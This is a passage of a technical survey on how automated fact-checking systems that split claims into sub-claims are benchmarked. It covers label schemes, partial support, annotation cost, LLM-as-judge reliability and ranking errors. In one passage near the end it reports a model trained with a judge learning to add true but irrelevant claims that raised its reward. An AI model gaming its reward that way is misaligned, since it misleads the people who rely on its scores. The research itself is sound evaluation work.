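FactLens has 733 claims, which Mitra and colleagues took from CoverBench, a collection of difficult claims from several fields. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generated the sub-claims, and two annotators reviewed and corrected them. CoverBench supplies the evidence and a true or false label for each whole claim.

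Mitra and colleagues say the benchmark has labels for each sub-claim, but the only sub-claim labels whose origin they explain come from GPT-4o-mini. They compare that model's output with human labels only for whole claims, counting a claim as false if the model rejects any part of it.

One example claim places the Aeglidae, a family of freshwater crustaceans, in two biological groups. GPT-4o-mini labels one placement correct and the other incorrect, and the claim as a whole is false. The model may have found the error, but a false label on the whole claim does not show which placement is wrong.

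The other claim is that the performer Jeffry Denman co-starred in a Ken Ludwig musical, worked with notable people such as Mel Brooks, and earned praise from *The Houston Chronicle* as a scene stealer. GPT-4o-mini accepts all three parts, but the claim is false. A human label for each part would show whether the model accepted a false part or the split left the error out.

Mitra and colleagues report that the advantage of checking sub-claims separately, rather than checking the whole claim, grows with the number of sub-claims. The rule for combining labels may contribute to this. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of true sub-claims, its errors are independent, and one rejected sub-claim makes the whole claim false, it would reject 23% of true claims with five parts (1 − 0.95⁵). The rule therefore makes the answer "false" more likely for long claims, which raises the score if long claims in the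 dataset are more often false.

FactLens is more useful for studying how claims are split into sub-claims. On a scale from 1 to 3, both models scored at least 2.85 for coverage and for giving each sub-claim enough context. They scored below 1.9 for atomicity, mostly because a sub-claim often joined one subject to several objects. Mitra and colleagues used four qualities to predict whether the final verdict would be right, and invented content mattered most.

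### Rumours with evidence for each part

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* introduces a dataset with human verdicts on sub-claims. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues chose 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers checked by hand. Three PhD students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the smallest set of sentences that justified the label.

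The students worked from news articles published within two days of the event, so later reporting could not reveal the answer. Their agreement on 300 shared sub-claims was 0.81 on Bennett's S, a measure that assumes each label is equally likely by chance. With three labels, this means they agreed on about 87% of the sub-claims. Only 8.3% of the sub-claims (about 97) are false, so the dataset has few examples of errors to detect.

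The researchers used it to test when splitting helps Qwen3-14B decide whether a whole rumour is true:

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 56.4% |
| Sub-claims with human labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7% |
| Sub-claims with human labels and their own evidence | 62.7% |
| Sub-claims with their own evidence but no labels | 54.9% |
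| Sub-claims with the model's labels and their own evidence | 59.6% |
| Sub-claims with the model's labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4% |

Matching evidence to sub-claims helped only when the model also had labels for the sub-claims. Without labels, the model did slightly worse than when it judged the whole claim. The model's own labels recovered about half of the gain, although results in that setting varied by several points between runs. When the evidence was not matched to sub-claims, the model's own labels made its performance much worse.

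Four of the six settings in this comparison need human labels or separate evidence for the sub-claims, which a dataset with only whole-claim verdicts does not provide. The comparison does not test search, because the researchers supplied the articles to keep failures to find evidence from affecting the results.

### Benchmarks that start from citations

Another group of benchmarks starts from an answer with citations and asks whether the cited passages support it. The most influential early measures come from ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). For each statement in an answer, an entailment model reads the cited passages:

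- *Citation recall* is 1 if the passages together entail the statement, and 0 otherwise.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are useful. A citation is useful if the statement has a recall of 1 and either the passage entails the statement alone, or the other passages no longer entail it once that passage is removed.

Suppose an answer states that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Passage A places the riots in Los Angeles County, passage B describes that county as the most populous, and passage C is about a Los Angeles basketball team.

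| Passages cited | Citation recall | Useful citations | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | A and B | 100% |
| A, B and C | 1 | A and B | 67% |
| A | 0 | None | 0% |
| C | 0 | None | 0% |

These measures penalise irrelevant passages, which the FEVER score does not. Like the FEVER score, they give no partial credit for incomplete evidence. Citing only A, which supports half of the statement, scores the same as citing an unrelated article.

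Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, separate these cases. Their benchmark, CAQA, has 161,174 answers with citations in four categories:

- *Supportive:* the citation contains all the facts needed for the answer.
- *Partially supportive:* some of the necessary facts are missing.
- *Contradictory:* the facts lead to a different answer.
- *Irrelevant:* the citation contains nothing from which to infer the answer.

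In one example of partial support, the answer is that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*. The cited passage confirms that he starred in the film but does not name his character.

Software generated the dataset from Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and works. The software started with the facts that lead to an answer. It deleted some of them to make a citation partially supportive, or replaced the answer with another item of the same type to make a citation contradictory. ChatGPT then turned the resulting facts into prose.

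This method needs few resources and shows which fact is missing, but it can assign the wrong category. In one example labelled contradictory, the answer names George Pal as the director of a production called *Puppetoons*, while the citation names Arnold Leibovit as the director of *The Puppetoon Movie* in 1987. Both statements could be true, because they refer to different works.

Partial support was the hardest category for most models. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.77 on supportive citations but 0.46 on partially supportive ones. Adding examples raised the score for partial support to 0.52. Hu and colleagues found that models often labelled citations as supportive when they only shared keywords with the answer.

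After training on CAQA, Vicuna-13B scored 0.92 on partial support, but only 0.24 on 215 answers from ALCE that people had labelled with the same four categories. It had probably learned to recognise passages from which software had deleted a fact, which helps little with passages that people wrote.

In a further test of 200 partially supportive cases, human annotators and models judged what share of an answer's facts the citations supported. The annotators put it at 58%, GPT-4 at 84%, and the models trained on CAQA at 18% or 19%. A model can therefore learn to apply the label "partially supportive" without being able to tell which parts have support.

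These benchmarks use short answers. The strongest recent test on long reports, by Onweller and colleagues, covers real searches and current systems. Its results can rank systems, but a language model judged the support, so the test provides no human labels for testing a new checker.

### Where partial support begins

Counting partial support can change scores a lot, since most of Claude Opus 5's claims in Zhang and colleagues' clinical test were only partially supported. The benchmarks also define partial support differently.

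Wang and colleagues use the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. Suppose one passage confirms only that Musk is the CEO. Another confirms this but names someone else as chief engineer. The benchmarks' definitions lead to these labels for the whole claim:

| Benchmark | Passage omits the other roles | Passage contradicts one role |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | NEI | Refuted |
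| WiCE | Partially Supported | Partially Supported |
| Factcheck-Bench | Partial support | Refute |
| CAQA | Partially supportive | Contradictory |

WiCE gives the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. A checker trained on WiCE could therefore treat an error as a gap in the evidence.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) examines most closely how reliably people and models apply the label. It uses 800 claims that a small language model, Qwen3-4B, extracted from reviews of papers submitted to two machine learning conferences. A system must decide whether the reviewed paper supports each claim.

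They define a claim as Partially Supported when the paper supports only a qualified or incomplete version of it. In their example, a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all others, but the paper shows that it outperforms only most of them. Under FEVEROUS's rules, this claim would be Refuted, because a single better method disproves it.

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every claim separately, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed. Two other annotators labelled 300 of the claims by hand. The two sets of labels matched on 271 claims (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.87:

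| Human label | Automated: Supported | Automated: Partially Supported | Automated: Not Supported | Automated: Not Determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 65 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Partially Supported | 2 | 102 | 3 | 0 |
| Not Supported | 1 | 7 | 69 | 1 |
| Not Determined | 1 | 0 | 2 | 35 |

Of the 29 disagreements, 20 involved partial support. In 15 of these, the automated label was Partially Supported and the annotators had chosen a firmer label. Only three claims were Supported in one set and Not Supported in the other, so people and models differed mainly over where to draw the boundary of partial support.

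The 90.3% figure overstates what the models can do alone, because they agreed with each other on only 60% of the 800 claims and a person chose the "automated" label for the other 40%.

What the labellers read also matters. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues made one set of labels from the authors' replies to the reviewers and another from the papers. The 90.3% from the comparison with human labels must refer to the set made from the replies. They present the comparison as a test of the set made from the papers, but that set has only 93 Partially Supported claims in total, and the comparison has 117.

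The two sets differ greatly:

| Source of the labels | Supported | Partially Supported | Not Supported | Not Determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' replies | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| The paper | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

The two sets of labels match on only 175 of the 800 claims, or 21.9%. Given the totals in the table, unrelated labels would match on about 20.4%. Kappa is therefore about 0.02, so knowing one label is almost no help in predicting the other. An author who replies "yes, but" to a criticism concedes part of it, and a labeller may record partial support even if the paper does not address the point.

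This also affects the results for automatic checkers. When models were given the full paper, Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on the 300 hand-labelled claims, at 37.7%. Always answering Partially Supported would have scored 35.7%. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of reasoning about reviewers' claims. Another likely cause is that the models were given only the paper, while the human labels closely follow those made from the authors' replies.

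### The combination that is missing

The table compares the datasets with FEVER and FEVEROUS:

| Dataset | Who wrote the sub-claims | Who labelled them | Evidence for each sub-claim | Search required | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | No sub-claims | One human verdict per claim | No | Wikipedia | 185,445 claims |
| FEVEROUS | No sub-claims | One human verdict per claim | No | Wikipedia, including tables | 87,026 claims |
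| WiCE | GPT-3.5, with human corrections in the development and test sets | Three to five crowd workers | Yes | Only within the cited articles | 1,967 claims, 5,377 sub-claims |
| Factcheck-Bench | ChatGPT, with human corrections | Pairs of trained annotators | Yes, five passages | Open web | 94 answers, 678 sub-claims |
| FactLens | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with human corrections | GPT-4o-mini | No | None | 733 claims |
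| Twitter rumours | GPT-3.5, with human checks | Three PhD students | Yes | None | 399 claims, 1,169 sub-claims |
| CAQA | Software, from a database | Software | No, citations cover the whole answer | None | 161,174 answers |
| Peerify | Qwen3-4B | Two models and a human arbiter, with 300 also labelled by hand | No | Only within the paper | 800 claims |

*Peerify also has 500 statements taken directly from papers. These have recorded evidence, but all of them are Supported.*

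Factcheck-Bench has human labels, evidence for each sub-claim and a search of the open web, but it does not score the evidence that a new system retrieves. A system could identify a sub-claim as false by luck or from memory and receive full credit. The five passages per sub-claim would not be a good reference for scoring retrieved evidence, since most are irrelevant and a third of the sub-claims needed a further search.

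FEVEROUS gives each claim a human label and a sufficient set of evidence, and credits a system only if it finds both. No dataset in the table applies this standard to each sub-claim, and none records individual table cells as evidence for each sub-claim. False sub-claims are also scarce. The Twitter rumours and Factcheck-Bench together have about 250 that people labelled as false, and WiCE does not separate false sub-claims from unsupported ones.

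Other benchmarks in use in 2026 do not fill the gap. *GPE* (2026), which tests whether systems can withstand malicious documents among their evidence, includes labels for sub-claims. One example is the claim that Tim Cook leaves Apple and then replaces Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. Labels for the two parts would show which one is wrong, while a verdict of half-true would not. The benchmark supplies documents for the whole claim, so it does not test an open search for evidence on each part.

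Tests with open search still use one verdict per claim. *OpenFC* (2026) uses AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++. QuanTemp++ has 15,514 claims about numbers, each labelled True, False or Conflicting, and a shared collection of about 165,700 pieces of evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares retrieval and verdicts on four datasets, also with one verdict per claim.

Cost is probably the main reason. A WiCE worker typically took five minutes to label the parts of one claim, with the cited article already open. Having three people do the same for every FEVEROUS claim would take about 21,800 hours, more than five times as long as one pass through the original annotation. It would cost about $326,000 at the $15 an hour that Kamoi and colleagues had intended to pay.

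An open search for evidence would add to the annotation work. Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 15 to 30 minutes for an answer of 50 to 150 words, even with software that split the text and proposed evidence. Without the software, a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. Two people worked on each answer and then resolved their disagreements.

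The hardest sub-claims also take the longest to label, because an annotator can stop searching once a sentence confirms a fact but has no clear point at which to stop looking for evidence that may not exist.

People also choose different evidence even when they agree on the label. In WiCE, the workers who chose the majority label all selected exactly the same sentences for only 56.1% of Supported sub-claims and 34.4% of Partially Supported ones. A fair answer key would need several evidence sets for each sub-claim, and it would still be incomplete on the open web.

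Web pages also disappear. While building the development set, Kamoi and colleagues lost 24.3% of the remaining claims because a cited page was missing from their web archive. They then lost 14.9% of the rest because software could not process the page. A benchmark with evidence from the open web therefore has to store its own copies, or the evidence for some of its sub-claims will eventually be impossible to check.

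## How new systems are evaluated when no benchmark fits

A system might split a claim into parts and return a label and a source for each one. For the *Red Sundown* variant that wrongly names Jack Arnold as screenwriter, it should reject that part, accept the other four and cite a cell or sentence for all five. No existing benchmark scores this whole output, so developers need a substitute. They can combine the labels into one verdict and report accuracy on whole claims, or have a language model label the sub-claims and use its labels as the answer key. They can also check a small sample by hand, or have a language model grade each answer.

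Magomere and colleagues used three of these methods to evaluate DAD (Distill-Align-Decompose), the claim splitter they trained partly by rewarding correct verdicts. They reported verdict scores, rated a sample of splits by hand, and had a language model judge the splits during training.

### Combining the labels into one verdict

This test is the easiest to run because it needs only a dataset with verdicts. Magomere and colleagues ran it on six test sets. Four contain sentences or short passages from chatbot biographies, and a passage counts as Supported only if the checking model accepts every sub-claim. The other two, FELM and BingChat, contain whole chatbot answers. For these, the researchers combined the sub-claims' probabilities with a harmonic mean and called an answer Supported if the result exceeded 0.5. DAD's average F1 was 71.75%, compared with 69.76% for VeriScore's prompt and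 65.51% for FActScore's.

Such a score shows how often a splitter and a checker reach the right verdict together. It says much less about the labels behind the verdict. Suppose a claim has five parts, each either true or false, and a system judges each part correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It gets all five right in 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases. If one rejected part is enough to refute the claim, the chance of a right verdict depends on how many parts are false:

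| False parts in the claim | All five labels right | Verdict right | Verdict right despite a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0% |
| One | 59.0% | 93.4% | 34.4% |
| Two | 59.0% | 99.3% | 40.2% |

If one of the five parts is false, the verdict is wrong only when the system accepts that part (10%) and also accepts the four true ones (0.9⁴ = 65.6%), which happens 6.6% of the time. In another 3.4% of cases, the system accepts the false part but also rejects at least one true part, so its verdict is right by accident.

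The same system would therefore score 59% on a test set of true claims and 99% on a set where every claim has two errors. Most AVeriTeC claims are Refuted, so a system can get a high verdict score there even with many wrong labels.

The choice of average can also change which system looks better. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) introduces DyDecomp, which trains a small program to decide when to split a claim further, because some checkers do worse on the smallest facts than on slightly larger ones. DyDecomp beat DAD on BingChat by 67.60% to 59.21%. But it recognised 93.69% of the supported answers and only 8.02% of the unsupported ones, while DAD recognised 61.06% and 50.00%. Giving the two rates equal weight puts DAD ahead, by about 55.5% to 50.9%.

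Magomere and colleagues call their measure macro-F1, which should average the F1 scores for both labels. But the two BingChat scores match their recall figures only if they are F1 scores for the Supported label alone. Macro-F1 from the same figures would be about 41% for DyDecomp and 55% for DAD, which reverses the ranking of the two. The FELM scores probably have the same problem. If so, the overall averages mix two measures.

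Results also depend on the checker. DAD's F1 on BingChat fell from 59.21% to 18.70% when Magomere and colleagues paired it with ClearCheck, a checker it had not been trained with. They attribute the fall to long answers, which split into more than 30 sub-claims on average, and to ClearCheck's tendency to reject too much.

### Whether splitting improves verdicts

Developers often justify splitting by showing that it raises verdict accuracy. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this with three splitting methods, three checkers and four datasets. They reduced all labels to Supported and Unsupported, so a claim that WiCE calls Partially Supported became Unsupported, as did a political claim rated half-true. The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on each label, for which guessing scores 50%:

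| Test set and checker | No splitting | VeriScore's method | WiCE's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On WiCE, splitting gave the weak checker, AlignScore, at most 2 points and cost the stronger one between 3 and 9. Hu, Long and Wang explain this as a trade-off. Smaller statements are easier to judge, but each one needs its own search, and both splitting and searching introduce errors:

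change in accuracy = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on statements of that size, e is the chance that a search for the whole claim goes wrong, and E is the combined chance of an error in splitting or in any of the searches. If e were 5% and E were 15% (both invented values), a weak checker that is right on 60% of whole claims and 80% of parts would gain 11 percentage points from splitting. A strong checker that is right on 85% of whole claims and 90% of parts would lose about 4. Hu, Long and Wang did not measure E or e, so the formula describes the pattern but does not predict when splitting stops helping.

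They tested the trade-off by joining statements from BingChat into 3,000 texts of one to nine statements, then telling GPT-4o exactly how many sub-claims to produce. For texts with one statement, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For texts with nine statements, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six sub-claims, then fell to 0.62 with nine.

Another of their tests is less convincing because its labels did not cover all of the text being checked. They lengthened WiCE claims by adding the sentences that precede them on Wikipedia, but kept the original labels. Splitting the lengthened claims helped by at most 1 point.

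Splitting a claim into sub-claims can make verification less accurate, partly because the splits themselves contain errors. Hu, Long and Wang looked at cases where only the unsplit claim got the right verdict, and found sub-claims with missing context, vague references, needless fragments and changes of meaning. When GPT-4o identified such errors and revised FActScore's splits of the FELM answers, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

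Other researchers have also found mixed effects. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and inconsistent changes for smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that turning claims about numbers into questions improved verdicts, especially for claims labelled Conflicting. It attributes the gain to better evidence for claims that are partly correct.

### When each part has its own evidence

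*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests how the evidence supplied with sub-claims affects verification. In its experiments on Twitter rumours, Qwen3-14B judged each claim from its sub-claims, which came either with their own evidence ("aligned") or with all the evidence for the whole claim ("repeated").

When the model also had PhD students' labels for the sub-claims, the gain of about 6 points from aligned evidence was statistically significant, but the gain of about 2 points from repeated evidence was not (p = 0.124). The experiment left out rumours with the verdict Unverified, so these results cover about 274 claims.

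The researchers also tried two larger collections of real claims: MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and COVID-Fact. They took 1,181 complex claims from one and 163 from the other. Neither collection has human labels or separate evidence for sub-claims, as the researchers note, so they could test only repeated evidence without labels:

| Dataset | Whole claim, macro-F1 | Sub-claims with repeated evidence and no labels |
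|---|---|---|
| Twitter rumours | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| COVID-Fact | 73.7% | 72.5% |
| MMM-Fact | 75.5% | 68.8% |

The loss on MMM-Fact is large and statistically significant, while the one on COVID-Fact could easily be due to chance. But repeating the evidence did no harm on the rumours. The only clear gain in the study required both matched evidence and human labels, which a new system has to produce itself.

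With Qwen's own labels and repeated evidence, the model scored 43.4%, barely above the roughly 41% it would get by always answering True, so it had almost stopped distinguishing true rumours from false ones. The results with Qwen's own labels appear to come from the test portion alone, which contains only about 55 True or False claims.

Even with the correct label for every part, the model's macro-F1 stayed below 63%. One reason is that a rumour's verdict does not always follow from the labels of its parts. A tweet about the Germanwings crash of 2015 gave the airline, the place and the route correctly but put 148 people on board instead of 150. The students labelled that part false, but the tweet's verdict is True because the researchers considered the other facts more important so soon after the crash. A system that labelled all four parts correctly and applied FEVEROUS's rule would get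 this verdict wrong.

The prompts may also explain some of the differences. The prompt for whole claims included the advice "Avoid requiring perfection" and a note that a claim can be true even if some evidence is incomplete. The prompts for sub-claims included neither.

These results fit with those of Hu, Long and Wang, who used a search engine to find separate evidence for each sub-claim and found that splitting claims often made verdicts worse. Separate evidence seems to help only if it is the right evidence. Stronger checkers gained least in their tests, so splitting may do little for the verdicts of current models. It could still be worth doing to show an editor which part of a claim is wrong, but verdict accuracy does not measure that.

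### Labels from a language model

A developer who wants scores for individual sub-claims can have a language model write the reference labels, as Mitra and colleagues appear to have done for FactLens. The score then measures agreement with that model, so a system that labels a sub-claim correctly is marked wrong if the model mislabeled it.

In the rumour study, Qwen3-14B was given the evidence for the whole claim and matched the students' labels on 55.4% of the sub-claims they had marked true or false. If Qwen's labels were the answer key, a perfect system would score 55.4% on those sub-claims. Qwen identified 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of the sub-claims it called false were false. Stronger models would produce a more accurate answer key, but measuring the improvement would require human labels.

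An answer key of this kind usually covers only the labels. To score sources as well, the developer would need the model to record evidence for each part of a claim, and that evidence would have the same problems of incompleteness as gold evidence from human annotators.

### A small sample checked by hand

Human checking avoids dependence on a model's judgement but limits the sample size. Magomere and colleagues split 25 chatbot answers with DAD and three other methods, which produced 429 sentences to rate. Three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, answered yes or no on whether the sub-claims were verifiable, coherent, clear, complete and free of repetition. All three gave the same answer in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality, with kappas between 0.5 and 0.88.

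None of the five qualities concerns whether a sub-claim is true or whether the evidence supports it. That is reasonable for a splitter, but it left the labels in DAD's pipeline tested only by whether they led to the right verdict. Developers whose system also returns labels and sources would have to check those by hand too.

Evaluators would need to check more than a few dozen sub-claims. If a system is right on 90 of 100, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, and the range is wider when many sub-claims come from the same answer. Telling a system with 90% accuracy from one with 85% would take about 680 sub-claims for each, if the two samples are separate. At four minutes per item, which is what annotators needed for *Verifying the Verifiers*, one annotator would need about 45 hours per system.

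Recall on false sub-claims is also hard to measure with a small sample. They make up 8.3% of the sub-claims in the Twitter rumours, so a similar sample of 100 would contain about eight, and missing one more would lower recall by about 12 points.

Annotators may also follow the output they are checking. Factcheck-Bench's annotators started from ChatGPT's splits. Wang and colleagues report that where the number of sub-claims stayed the same, the annotators' wording overlapped with ChatGPT's by 88%.

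### A language model as judge

A developer can show a language model each sub-claim with the system's label and source, and ask whether the source justifies the label. This requires no answer key prepared in advance, and it can accept evidence that no annotator recorded. It is the only one of the four methods that can cheaply check the source for every part of a claim. But a judge that reads only the system's output will miss contrary evidence elsewhere and any part of the claim that the system left out.

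Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked such automatic judgements against human labels. They trained one language model with five published methods meant to make answers more accurate, then scored the answers with VeriScore. Two authors labelled 300 of the extracted claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore had accepted half of these claims and rejected the other half.

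VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of the claims, while the annotators matched each other on 78%, so by that comparison it looks as good as a person. It was much less reliable when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted and only 65% of those it had rejected.

VeriScore gave the untrained model's biographies a precision of 35%, but if the audit's error rates applied to them, about 57% of the claims would actually have support (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). The error would be larger for a model with more rejected claims, so it would not cancel out in a comparison between models.

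Amatya and colleagues found that several other choices moved the scores more than the training methods did:

- *Evidence:* Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for most models and changed their order.
- *Relevance:* VeriScore gives credit for supported claims that have nothing to do with the question. Removing these lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. The filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, so the true effect is smaller.
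- *Extraction:* Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- *Empty answers:* One method, FAITH, taught the model to reply in a word or two, which often left no claim to check. Its precision on general questions was 10.1% if such answers counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

Another risk is that a system trained with a judge can learn what the judge rewards. One of the five methods rewards supported claims and gives little weight to relevance. After training with it, 36% of the model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Magomere and colleagues also used a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, to grade DAD's sub-claims against a checklist during training. Their main results come from verdicts and human ratings, which reduces the risk that DAD only learned to satisfy its judge.

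### Errors in human labels

Human labels also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* checked the labels of 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including WiCE. Four language models judged every example. Where at least one disagreed with the dataset's label, three automatic judges examined its reasoning, and people reviewed the 344 examples that passed this check. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples. In the other 68, the model was wrong.

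Wrong and ambiguous examples make up 16% of the collection. The researchers warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. Of the 100 examples from WiCE, 10 were ambiguous.

Ambiguity most often came from incomplete context or unclear wording. One case depended on whether "Red Devils" meant Manchester United. A reader who knows the nickname would accept the statement, but others might not. In the first round, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples.

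Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the order of the leading systems. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, fell from second to fifth of nine, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4% to 81.2%. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and its score increased from 72.7% to 85.4%.

The method may have favoured general-purpose language models like o1. Reviewers saw an example only if a model of that kind had given it a different label, so mistakes that such models share with the annotators stayed in the data. The researchers left the four models that had flagged examples out of the ranking. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because models of the same type tend to make similar mistakes.

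### Claims that a model already knows

A model may also reach the right verdict from memory. Some benchmarks try to prevent this by using only claims published after the model's training data ends. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 to test whether this works.

Six language models were asked to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. The facts in each model's article were then compared with those in the journalist's article, using METEOR and two measures of similarity in meaning. A claim counted as potentially contaminated for a model if its scores passed the threshold on all three measures. Between 17% and 29% of the claims did, depending on the model.

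A new claim can rest on old facts. One such claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it from his birth in 2006 and the rule that senators must be at least 30. Other new claims concerned a 1986 law and a fireworks display that an English town cancelled in 2022 to protect a walrus.

With web search, all six models scored higher on the flagged claims than on the remaining claims, by 2.2 to 11.3 points in macro-F1 and 5.0 to 10.9 points in accuracy. The top model by macro-F1 changed from Gemini 3.0 Flash to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 led the next two models by only about 0.3 points on the remaining claims, too little to establish an order.

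Memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Facts that a model has memorised are often widely reported, which also makes them easier to find in a search. The detection method is also approximate. METEOR measures evidence poorly, as the AVeriTeC competitions showed, and the two other measures matched human judgements of contamination on 76% and 82% of a sample.

When a system returns sources, a correct label on a recent claim does not prove that the system needed the source. Checking this would require changing the source and seeing whether the label changes.

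### Whether substitutes can still rank systems

A common reply to these problems is that a developer only needs to know whether one system is better than another, not exactly how accurate each one is. Errors in the evaluation affect every system, so the ranking should stay the same.

An imperfect answer key can still rank systems correctly if its errors are independent of theirs. Suppose a key with two possible labels is right 90% of the time. A system with 95% accuracy would agree with it on 86% of sub-claims (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), and one with 85% accuracy would agree on 78%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the more accurate system still scores higher. If a third system used the same model that wrote the key and repeated all its labels, it would score 100% with only 90% accuracy and rank above the 95% system.

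Large differences between systems tend to remain after correction. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the rankings before and after correction correlate at 0.90. The best model stayed first, and the weakest four kept their places. All the changes were among four systems whose original scores were within 4 points of one another. Papers that introduce a new system often report gains of that size. For example, DAD's lead over VeriScore's prompt was 2 points.

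Published gains can also disappear when someone else measures them. When Amatya and colleagues trained the same model with all five methods, almost no result was significantly better than the untrained model's. The exceptions were a small gain for one method after the relevance filter and a higher precision for FAITH that came from its very short answers. The methods may still be useful, because the researchers trained each one only once and often for less time than its inventors had. But five separate papers had each reported an improvement on a different measure, and those results did not predict how the methods ranked on a common one.

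The ranking of systems can reverse when the dataset changes. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested the top two systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition and some simpler methods on four datasets. SANCTUARY, the runner-up, had the highest macro-F1 on three of them, including 70.0% on SciFact. On ClimateCheck, which contains social media posts about the climate, it scored 31.5%, slightly below random guessing, while a simple classifier given only the words of the claim scored 59.5%.

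Poor evidence was one cause. Giving Llama 3.1 70B retrieved passages raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC from 64.0% to 70.8% but lowered it on ClimateCheck from 53.9% to 34.5%. Replacing retrieved passages with gold evidence improved accuracy by 14 to 22 points across two models and the four datasets. The researchers treat differences below about 5 points as annotation noise. They left out FEVER and FEVEROUS because the datasets were too large for their computing budget.

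The ranking of the two competition systems also depended on whether evidence counted, even on a single dataset. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY gave more correct verdicts (70.9% against 60.6%), but AIC CTU, the competition's winner, scored higher when evidence counted too (53.6% against 22.0%). The evidence score was the old one based on METEOR, so it is a weak basis for preferring AIC CTU.

For systems that label sub-claims, the reply has a more basic problem, because a verdict score can rank them in the wrong order even when the data has no errors. In a test set where half the claims are true and half have one false part out of five, the system from the earlier example, which judges each part correctly 90% of the time, gets 76% of the verdicts right. A system that got 80% right but marked one of the five parts as false at random whenever it rejected a claim would rank higher. It would identify the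 false part in only 16% of the false claims, while the first system rejects that part in 90% of them.

The rumour study includes a small empirical test of the same point. Besides Qwen, the researchers trained a graph neural network, which works on the links between tweets and news articles, to label sub-claims. Qwen was clearly better, with a macro-F1 of 56.9% against the network's 45.8%. It found 31% of the false sub-claims, compared with 4% for the network.

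The researchers then gave each set of labels to Qwen to decide the verdicts. With aligned evidence, macro-F1 was 59.6% using Qwen's labels and 58.4% using the network's. With repeated evidence, the network's labels scored slightly higher, at 44.2% against 43.4%. The researchers suggest that the network did well because it often answered Unverified, which harms the final verdict less than a wrong label does. The test cannot confirm that explanation, because it used so few claims and the network's results with aligned evidence varied by 12 points between runs. The verdict scores alone do not show that one system found about eight times as many false sub-claims as the other.
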